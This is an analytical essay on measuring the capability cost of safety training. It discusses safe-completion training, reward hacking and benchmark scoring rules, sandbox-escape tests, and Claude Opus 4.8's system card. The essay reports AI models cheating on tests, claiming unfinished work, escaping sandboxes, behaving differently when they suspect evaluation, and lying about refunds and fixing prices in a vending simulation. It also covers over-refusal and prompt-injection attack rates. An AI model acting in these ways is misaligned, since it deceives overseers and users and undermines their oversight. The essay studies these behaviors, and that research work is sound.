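To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but they had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. The researchers also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, though those two models differ in many other ways.

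Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts that ChatGPT users had written on topics related to illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or the names of the models.

| Reviewers' judgment | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
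| Mean safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of pairs in which this answer was more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

In the controlled pair, reviewers preferred the safe-completion model's answer for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with ties in 17%. The difference in mean safety is 0.06 points, nearly five times its standard error. The standard error seems to treat every rating as independent, even though several people rated the same answer. If the true standard error were twice as large, the difference would still be about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

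The researchers also used a reasoning model to grade answers to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. By its grades, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on ambiguous requests and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, the safe-completion model matched the refusal-trained model on safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

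This is good evidence that OpenAI found a better kind of safety training. It combines a controlled pair, human reviewers and an automatic grader, and their results broadly agree. OpenAI also compared the method with its own previous practice, which is a more demanding baseline on the safety measures than a model with no safety training.

### Costs outside the safe-completions comparison

A more demanding safety baseline is a less useful one for finding the alignment tax. Write U for the helpfulness of the same model without safety training, R for the refusal-trained version and S for the safe-completion version. The experiment measures

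S − R = (U − R) − (U − S)

The first bracket is the tax under refusal training, and the second is the tax under safe-completion training. A positive result means that OpenAI lowered the tax. The remaining tax is unknown and could be large or close to zero, because the researchers did not train the version needed to measure U.

In the automatic grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point out of four. A bare refusal gets 1, an answer that offers safety education gets 2, and one that suggests useful alternatives gets 3. A model can therefore gain two points on a request for help with a crime without helping with it. Such replies make for a better product and may greatly help a user in distress, but the higher scores are little evidence of how safety training affects helpfulness on legitimate requests. On harmless and ambiguous requests, the gains were statistically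 significant but small.

Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over the answers that the grader had marked as safe, so that dangerous answers wouldn't earn credit for being useful. On the fireworks question, o3 gave the calculation, while GPT-5 referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data. GPT-5's answer is less useful to a licensed display operator, but if the grader marks o3's answer as unsafe, that answer is left out of o3's average and the loss doesn't show up in the comparison. The human reviewers judged helpfulness without this restriction, and such cases may account for some of the 30% of pairs in which they preferred the refusal-trained model.

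Part of the gain may also come from the new policy. If the refusal-trained model learned the older, stricter rules, it had to refuse requests that the other model could answer in general terms. Comparing against a model trained to refuse under the new policy would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the rules.

All the test prompts concerned sensitive subjects, because that is where the researchers expected the two methods to differ. The experiment therefore has no results for mathematics, everyday programming or long tasks with tools. A change in how a model handles dangerous questions plausibly doesn't affect its algebra, but the experiment doesn't test this.

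The charts in OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, use the less controlled comparison, between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but in the controlled pair, safety on malicious requests hardly changed. This suggests that much of GPT-5's improvement on malicious requests came from something other than the new reward, such as a more capable model or other training data. The researchers also suggest that stronger models may learn the method better.

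OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports both the share of safe answers and a measure of false refusals, "not_overrefuse", in its standard evaluation of disallowed content. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports only the share of safe answers in its evaluations of disallowed content. Safe-completion training also makes refusal counts harder to interpret, because a model that only partly answers a harmless request has not refused. Its false-refusal rate can therefore fall while some users get less help than before.

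### Honesty training and tasks that a model cannot finish

Safety training might make a model do less in ways other than refusal. OpenAI had found that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed work it had not done. For GPT-5 Thinking, it built training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some programming tasks required network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or removed an image that the question referred to.

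On programming tasks with such an obstacle, OpenAI found deceptive answers in 47% of o3's attempts and 17% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The rates were 61% and 11% with broken browsing tools, and 87% and 9% with missing images. In a large sample representing real use, an automatic monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a nearly final version of GPT-5 Thinking. These comparisons are between a model and its predecessor, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the honesty training.

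The corresponding cost would be that the model gives up on tasks it could have done. Tests made up only of impossible tasks can't detect this, because giving up is always the right response. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, which includes some unanswerable questions, and reported that recall, the share of those questions the model declined, rose from 0.44 to 0.53. But a model that declined every question would have a recall of 1, so we also need to know how often the model declines answerable questions.

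SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gives a better view because it records both right and wrong answers. OpenAI's figures appear to be shares of all questions, which leaves the remainder as questions the model did not answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

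The large model declined to answer slightly more often and gave no fewer correct answers. The small one left half the questions unanswered and scored two percentage points lower on accuracy than o4-mini, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. This would count as a regression on a benchmark that scores only correct answers, though most people who rely on the answers would probably consider it an improvement. These figures, too, reflect every other change between the two generations as well as the honesty training.

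A more controlled design starts from one model and trains it further. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, did this with o3 and o4-mini in September 2025. Their anti-scheming training, meant to stop the models from pursuing hidden goals, reduced the rate of covert actions. As with GPT-5-Mini, this design doesn't measure any capability lost to earlier safety training.

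The fall in covert actions is a safety result, and it does not reveal a capability cost. For that, the original and the retrained model have to attempt the same legitimate tasks. Long agentic tasks are especially informative, because a small amount of excess caution can build up over many steps. If the training made a model stop needlessly at 1% of steps, a test with one step per question would show a loss of about 1%. On tasks of 50 steps, the model would get through without a needless stop only

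0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

of the time, so it would fail about 39% of the tasks that it could otherwise have finished. A flat score on short exam questions is therefore weak evidence about this kind of work.

OpenAI's December 2025 work on training models to confess misconduct should be less exposed to this problem, because a confession written after an answer can't change that answer. Any capability cost would have to come from the training's effect on the model's other answers, or from the computing power needed to write the confessions.

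## Training models not to cheat: how the scoring rule sets the apparent cost

Reward hacking can inflate the unconstrained model's score. If a model has learned to copy the expected answers from a test's files, its score includes tasks it never solved. When the developer trains the next version not to do this, the score may fall even though the new model is just as able. Developers who subtract the new score from the old one, as is usual, will then count the fall as an alignment tax.

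### Three ways to score the same two models

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, Model A, which had no training against cheating, solves 60, cheats on 15 and fails 25. Model B, which had such training, solves 62 and fails 38.

| Treatment of cheating | Model A | Model B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as success | 75% | 62% | 13 points worse |
| Count it as failure | 60% | 62% | 2 points better |
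| Discard those attempts | 71% (60 of 85) | 62% | 9 points worse |

To find the alignment tax, the developer needs to know how many tasks A would have solved if it had been unable to cheat. Write q for the share of the 15 tasks that A could have solved honestly. Then

alignment tax = (60 + 15q) − 62 = 15q − 2

Counting cheating as success amounts to assuming that A could have solved all 15 tasks honestly, and counting it as failure amounts to assuming that it could have solved none. Discarding the attempts amounts to assuming that A would have solved the 15 tasks at the same rate as the other 85, about 71%, which is probably too high if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. The two models are equally able if A could have solved two of the 15 tasks honestly. If it could have solved more, the training reduced capability.

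A larger benchmark would reduce the chance error in all three results, but they would still disagree. The strict rule, which counts cheating as failure, also depends on detecting the cheating. If the developer's monitor missed five of A's 15 cases, A would score 65% under this rule, and B would look three points worse instead of two points better.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the choice of scoring rule changed a published result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model itself runs.

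METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
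| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The interval around 71 hours is very wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. The small number of long tasks may also explain why the values are so far apart. The horizon depends on where the success rate drops to one half, and with few long tasks to fix that point, it can move a long way when several of them switch from failure to success.

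Other evidence supports the lower end. METR concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The 11.3-hour figure is close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. But 11.3 hours could be too low, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on.

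A developer that used GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline could report either a gain or a loss in capability, depending on the scoring rule. A successor that never cheats and has a horizon of 20 hours would show a 77% gain if the baseline's horizon were scored as 11.3 hours, but a 93% loss if it were scored as 270 hours.

### Benchmark passes that depended on cheating

The same problem affects ordinary comparisons between successive releases. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks, examined 3,810 successful attempts at agentic tasks. One language model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the success was legitimate, a second challenged the verdict, and a third decided the cases on which they disagreed. To label an attempt a violation, the judges needed evidence that the model had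 knowingly used a specific trick in a way that bore on the grade.

Many violations occurred on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, where models found the reference solution in the project's saved history. The table below counts tasks. The "cheating" column counts those where at least one successful attempt was a violation, and the last column counts the rest.

| Model | Tasks passed | With cheating | With no confirmed cheating |
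|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Both newer models passed fewer tasks, with Fable 5.1 down 13 from Fable 5 and Astra down 8 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If only passes without confirmed cheating count, Fable 5.1 gained 19 tasks and Astra gained 63. By the method from the worked example, Fable 5 is better than Fable 5.1 on these tasks only if it could have honestly solved more than 19 of the 36 on which it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Astra only if it could have honestly solved more than 63 of the 71 on which it cheated.

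The comparison may understate what Fable 5.1 can do. All 36 tasks it passed were among the 49 that Fable 5 had passed, so the count omits any task that only Fable 5.1 could do.

These figures are good evidence that cheating can hide an improvement, but weaker evidence about the effect of training. Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive because they did not give every model the same access to the internet or to the projects' history. A model that couldn't reach the saved solutions would have cheated less regardless of its training. The study also does not identify which training changes, if any, reduced cheating.

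The inflation also varies greatly between tests and between developers. Fable 5 cheated on 73% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the comparison but on only 1.5% of those from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. iAfrica reports that in a tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker used only 25 scenarios, and its rates may not carry over to other benchmarks. Still, a developer whose current model cheats often stands to lose more apparent capability by training it to stop.

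One remedy is to close the loophole before testing either model, because all three scoring rules give the same answer when no cheating remains. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Poolside did this for its own models. Poolside found that all four of the agentic benchmarks it used were open to cheating. It removed the saved solutions from the affected ones, checked its runs for the remaining tricks, and found no significant reward hacking. But a patch could block the recorded trick and still leave the same information available by another path, so Luo and colleagues ran new attempts on each task they repaired and judged those as well.

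### Penalties, cleaned data and permission to cheat

Inflated baselines make the cost of honesty look too high, but training against cheating could still have a real cost. Measuring it requires a task on which the researcher knows both the score the model earned and whether it did the work. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built one from an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both. The researchers therefore recorded two rewards:

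- The proxy reward is 1 if the checking program accepts the answer, even if the model has altered the program or the problem.
- The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem.

Reward hacking means getting a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Training used the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting, as a developer without access to the true reward would have to do.

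Of eight open models that went straight into reinforcement learning, six did not learn to cheat and got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats that the checking program had accepted. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final test, so it can have solved at most 3.7% honestly, though its proxy score was close to perfect. Cheating had displaced the skill that the training was supposed to teach, so successfully preventing it would probably have made the model more capable. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think that prevention had little benefit and might greatly reduce performance.

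Khalifa and colleagues note that others, including MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, had documented the same kind of tampering in the training of commercial models. To prevent it, developers can remove cheating examples from the data that a model imitates, reduce the reward when a monitor detects a cheat, or forbid cheating in the training prompt. They can also drop a training component that encourages misconduct, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8.

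Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. The developer leaves the faulty reward in place but adds a sentence to the training prompt that permits the cheating. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the model would otherwise learn to cheat on ordinary requests, but with the added sentence it learns to connect cheating with an unusual permission that users' requests won't normally contain.

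*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of a training prompt, ranging from encouraging hacking to forbidding it. The most permissive asks the model to hack at every opportunity and says this will help the developers understand their tests. Another says the only goal is to pass the grading script. A neutral version only describes the hacks, a fourth forbids them, and the last forbids them and adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

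Khalifa and colleagues also tried prompt changes, reward penalties and inoculation prompting, and examined the tradeoffs. In principle, inoculation prompting could itself reduce capability, because it permits cheating without changing the reward. The model can still earn full reward by cheating throughout training, so it may get less practice at the real task. A penalty, by contrast, changes the reward and pushes the model back toward solving the problem. A developer would have to weigh any capability lost through inoculation prompting against the benefit to the model's behavior elsewhere, and experiments with small models on an arithmetic game are a weak basis for estimating that loss in a large commercial model.

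Penalties work only as well as the monitor behind them. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected cheat earns 0, and the monitor detects a share d of cheats. Cheating then earns 1 − d on average, while an honest attempt earns p, the chance that the model can solve the task. Training favors honesty only if

p > 1 − d

With a monitor that catches 80% of cheats, cheating still earns a higher expected score than honest work on every task the model has less than a 20% chance of solving. These are the hard tasks, where a misleading score matters most. A larger penalty would help, but it would also make the monitor's mistakes more harmful.

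### Scenarios that a model can finish only by leaving the sandbox

In some tests, a model can complete most of the tasks only by cheating. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a Help Net Security article on the model Anthropic released in November 2026, reports the results of one such test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping the sandbox.

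| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If a share u of the scenarios have no solution inside the sandbox, a model that always stays inside can complete at most 1 − u of them, however capable it is. If u is 60%, for example, the limit is 40%. The escape rate fell by about 36 percentage points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If every escape had led to a finished task, that change alone would have lowered the completion rate by the same amount, which would look like a large loss of capability on a benchmark that counts completed tasks.

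Most customers would not regard the lower escape rate as a loss of capability, since they set up a sandbox to keep the model inside. The lower rate also does not show whether Mythos 5.2 could have escaped. To find out, a tester would have to give it permission to leave and see how often it succeeded.

The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to be meaningful, since its standard error is roughly 0.6 points with about 1,800 scenarios. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect models behaving better only during tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their conduct in real use harder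 to predict. METR had a related worry that if GPT-5.6 Sol's successors showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would also count as success under every scoring rule, so the training would appear to reduce capability less than it did.

### The loss of legitimate shortcuts

A model trained not to cheat may also stop taking shortcuts that its user would welcome. Programmers who find a bug in a public software library often check whether its maintainers have already published a fix. On a benchmark built from old bugs, the same search turns up the answer. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which found such lookups in 57% of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and searches of the project's saved history in 9%. Training that punished every lookup would keep these answers from inflating benchmark scores, but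 it might also make the model a worse assistant.

An imperfect monitor could accidentally make training produce this excess caution. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a legitimate shortcut always works, but the monitor wrongly flags it as cheating 30% of the time, which reduces the reward to 0. The shortcut's average reward is then 0.7. If a slower method is never flagged and succeeds 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.8, so training will favor it even though it fails more often.

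Such mistakes are plausible, because people disagree about where cheating begins. Two researchers at Scale AI independently sorted 39 attempts into legitimate passes, reward hacking and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and in every disagreement the same person was the harsher judge. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, avoids a single dividing line by giving each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first suspicious act, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass. A developer who penalized everything above 0.3 would punish some models that read a solution file but then did the work themselves.

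Fable 5.1 failed only one of the 13 tasks that Fable 5 passed without confirmed cheating, which is some evidence against a large loss. But 13 tasks are too few to rule out a sizable effect, and a benchmark that treats shortcuts as violations can't show whether a model also avoids shortcuts that are permitted. A better test would give the model the same tasks twice, once with the shortcut forbidden and once with it expressly allowed. The prompt that makes passing the grading script the only goal would suit the second run. If the model still avoided the shortcut when the user had allowed it, that would be a loss, similar to refusing a harmless request.

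Even this test could miss a loss of efficiency if it recorded only whether the model finished the task. A model that avoids a permitted shortcut may take several times as many steps to reach the same answer, so the user waits longer and pays for more computing power.

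## Claude Opus 4.8: a training component removed after it encouraged misbehavior

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped a training component that had taught the previous model, Opus 4.7, business skills and resistance to hostile agents. In its system card of 28 May 2026, Anthropic reports that the new model was more honest but earned much less in a simulated business. It was also easier to attack in several tests, so dropping the component may have reduced safety as well as capability.

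### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic explains the removal in a few sentences of the card's section on outside tests by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real vending businesses. It writes that the training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic doesn't say how much of the dishonesty the training caused, and it gives no rates of dishonesty with and without the training. It also doesn't describe the tasks or the reward.

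The misconduct is better documented. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all engaged in practices such as forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Business training could encourage this if the reward depended only on the final balance. A lie about a rival supplier's offer can lower a price as effectively as honest bargaining, and such training would have rewarded both equally. But this is a guess about the reward, and it doesn't explain the other two models' behavior. Either they had similar training, which is possible because Anthropic mentions Opus 4.7 only as an example, or the misconduct has other causes too.

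### A simulated year in the vending business

In the test, called Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers and bargains with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Suppliers may try to exploit the model, Futurism reports, and deliveries can arrive late or a trusted supplier can go out of business.

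Anthropic published balances for two levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic says the balances were lower because Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

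The size of the loss depends heavily on the effort setting. Most customers would see a loss closer to the 27% figure, since Anthropic made High the default for Opus 4.8. With more reasoning, Opus 4.7 earned more, while Opus 4.8 lost almost half its balance.

Andon Labs thinks this may be because Opus 4.8 forgot more of what had happened in its business on Max than on High. It wrote about five times as much reasoning on Max. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when it reaches the limit, the test software compacts the older material, which loses detail. The extra reasoning more than doubled the number of compactions.

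Opus 4.7 on Max wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.8 on High. Comparing those two runs gives a third estimate of the loss, 47%, and splits the gap at Max into two parts:

$10,937 − $2,992 = ($10,937 − $5,787) + ($5,787 − $2,992)

$7,945 = $5,150 + $2,795

The second part, about 35% of the gap, is a difference between two settings of the same model. The missing training probably did not directly cause this difference, because Opus 4.8 lacked that training on both settings.

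Some of the first part may not be lost ability either. Opus 4.7's balance may include money gained through misconduct, such as lying about refunds, much as a benchmark score can include tasks on which a model cheated. Nobody has published an estimate of that amount. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of runs or a standard error for the balances, so the chance error in all of these percentages is unknown.

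### Whether the missing training caused the loss

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ in more than one training component. Write B for the final balance, and "with" or "without" for the business training. Then

B(4.8 without) − B(4.7 with) = [B(4.8 without) − B(4.8 with)] + [B(4.8 with) − B(4.7 with)]

Anthropic published the left side. The first bracket is the effect of removing the training, and the second is the effect of everything else that changed. An ablation would measure the first bracket by training Opus 4.8 with and without that training, but Anthropic offers an explanation without an ablation to support it.

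The second bracket could be positive or negative. Opus 4.8 is a better model in most respects, which should have helped it in business. If those improvements were worth $1,000 on High, removing the training lost it $3,184 rather than the visible $2,184. The long reasoning on Max has the opposite effect, making the loss from the removal look larger than it was.

The model's failures support Anthropic's explanation. It got worse at bargaining and spotting scams, skills close to what the removed training taught. Excessive trust also seems to be common in models that haven't learned to expect dishonest suppliers. In an earlier round of the test, Andon Labs found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled mostly because it trusted its suppliers and surroundings too much.

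Other failures fit this explanation less well. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, accumulating overlapping notes with names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". The poor stocking could reflect a missing business skill, but the notes look more like a memory problem. Opus 4.8 also did badly on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Anthropic groups with image-related tests in a later card. A lack of negotiation training would not obviously cause that.

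A test of influence operations also provides evidence that Opus 4.8 did not lose a general ability to cope with opposition. Anthropic had helpful-only versions of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 run a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, in which the social media platform suspended accounts and put up other obstacles. Opus 4.8 completed 73.3% of the objectives, compared with 57.1% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did better mainly because it recovered from these obstacles more effectively and was more persistent.

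Anthropic's explanation is probably right for the scams and bad deals. The evidence that it explains the whole fall is much weaker, and these results can't be used to calculate the training's value in dollars.

The claim that removing the training improved the model's conduct has the same weakness. Andon Labs found none of the earlier deceptive or power-seeking conduct in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it reasoned that coordination was a permitted business strategy, agreed to it and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they left the cartel. In its summary of these tests, Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behavior seen before, but did not mention the price-fixing.

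### Prompt injection on four surfaces

Opus 4.8 also became more vulnerable to prompt injection in several settings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and succeeds if the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Anthropic connects the missing training only with Vending-Bench and gives no cause for the injection results, though training a model to resist adversarial agents might well help it resist prompt injection too.

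The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. In the rows for repeated attempts, a scenario counts as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt worked.

| Surface | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 100 attempts | 6.0 | 9.6 | not given | not given |
| Coding, 1 attempt | 2.3 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
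| Coding, 200 attempts | 60.0 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 7.1 | 50.0 | 14.3 | 57.1 |
| Browser, 1 attempt | 40.0 | 31.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 78.3 | 62.8 | 12.4 | 3.9 |

The tool-use figures come from a fixed set of attacks that Gray Swan collected from human testers. For coding and computer use (operating a graphical desktop), Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from failed attempts. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks.

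The largest regression was in computer use. Without safeguards, the repeated attack worked in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.7 and in seven against Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally robust, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. On coding, the success rate of a single attempt tripled, but repeated attempts worked about equally well against both models.

The improvement in browser use is harder to interpret because the testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on the other models, which gave Opus 4.8 an advantage. In a separate one-week contest, expert attackers worked directly against several models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 and more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.6 across tool use, coding and browsing combined.

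The missing training is one plausible cause of the lost robustness. Another is that Opus 4.8 became less likely to treat content of any kind as an attack, which would make it raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. Anthropic reports that the model less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, and considers the result on coding a better balance between robustness and false alarms. If this second explanation is right, users gained some helpfulness in exchange for the lost robustness. But Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates with these tests, so readers can't judge whether the exchange was a good one.

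### The claim that safeguards close the gap

Anthropic says the regression matters little in practice because its products have additional protection. Most of its agentic products use probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection. According to the card's summary, the safeguards close the gap between the two models.

With safeguards on both models, this claim is true only for browsing, where Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7. On coding, a single attempt was almost five times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. The claim fits the single-attempt coding result if Opus 4.8 is compared with Opus 4.7 *without* safeguards, since 2.1% is close to 2.3%, but Opus 4.7's users had safeguards too.

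On computer use, Opus 4.8 remained more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 under either comparison. The safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%, but they made no significant difference against an attacker with 200 attempts. That attacker succeeded in eight of 14 scenarios, compared with two for Opus 4.7. Critics of the card say Anthropic treats this fourfold increase too lightly, and the results support their criticism.

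The two rates for computer use also say something about where the weakness lies. If each attempt had an independent 5.1% chance, the chance that a scenario would withstand 200 attempts would be

0.949²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

so practically none would. Six of the 14 did. Opus 4.8 therefore seems vulnerable in particular situations and quite robust in others, and the average for a single attempt hides this.

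Safeguards could also make the alignment tax of the training change look smaller than it is. If a model loses robustness in training and the developer makes up for the loss with a detector, the final product looks unchanged and no benchmark score falls. But the developer has to run the detector, accept its false alarms and keep it working against new attacks, all of which count toward the alignment tax.

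### Harmful tasks that the model began too readily

Anthropic also tested whether the models refuse harmful tasks when they control a computer. The 112 tasks covered surveillance, spreading harmful content and large-scale abuse, and each model was given every task twice, once with reasoning and once without. Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of the time, with 41 failures in 224 attempts, and Opus 4.7 refused 89.3% of the time, with 24 failures.

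The difference is about 2.3 standard errors if every attempt counts as independent, but that assumption overstates the evidence because each model tried every task twice. Anthropic attributes most of the decline to Opus 4.8 starting tasks without scrutinizing their purpose. For example, it more often treated a request to collect public data as a purely technical job.

This explanation differs from the one for Vending-Bench, although both describe a model that trusts people too readily. The removed training might have taught Opus 4.7 to question other agents' motives, and some of that habit might have carried over to users. The results from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are evidence against such a broad effect. Refusals of malicious requests there rose from 91.2% to 95.1%, while the model completed slightly more of the legitimate security tasks.

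Subtracting capability scores, the usual method, doesn't capture losses like these because it relies on the assumption that safety moved in a single direction. Resisting manipulation is a capability when the attacker is selling overpriced drinks, but it is also a matter of safety when the attacker wants a user's private email. If removing the business training weakened this skill, the gain in honesty came with both lower earnings in the simulation and less robustness against attack.

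Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. Honest reports matter more than resistance to hidden instructions for a company whose agent handles only internal documents. An agent that browses its owner's email needs protection from strangers' instructions at least as much as it needs to report honestly. The trade-off may also be avoidable. The more capable Mythos Preview behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8 by Anthropic's measures, and none of the coding attacks worked against it with reasoning on. However, it showed the same bad business conduct as Opus 4.7.

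### Gains in honesty and general capability

Honesty also improved outside the vending business. In a test of how models report on their own programming work, Opus 4.8 was dishonest about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview and a seventeenth as often as Sonnet 4.6. In another test, its overconfidence fell to a tenth of Opus 4.7's level. It was also the first Claude model never to pass on flawed results without comment in a test for that behavior. Reckless actions and needless refusals became less common too.

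Removing one component can hardly account for all of this, since Anthropic also trains its models directly for honesty. The gains belong to the release as a whole. So do the capability results, most of which rose:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows in simulated companies) | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| MCP Atlas (multistep tool use) | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Finance Agent v2 (research in company filings) | 51.5% | 53.9% |
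| HealthBench Professional (clinical tasks) | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| BioMysteryBench (problems that human experts did not solve) | 24.7% | 40.0% |
| Toolathlon, average attempt (office and data tasks) | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| Toolathlon, solved in all three attempts | 52.8% | 48.1% |
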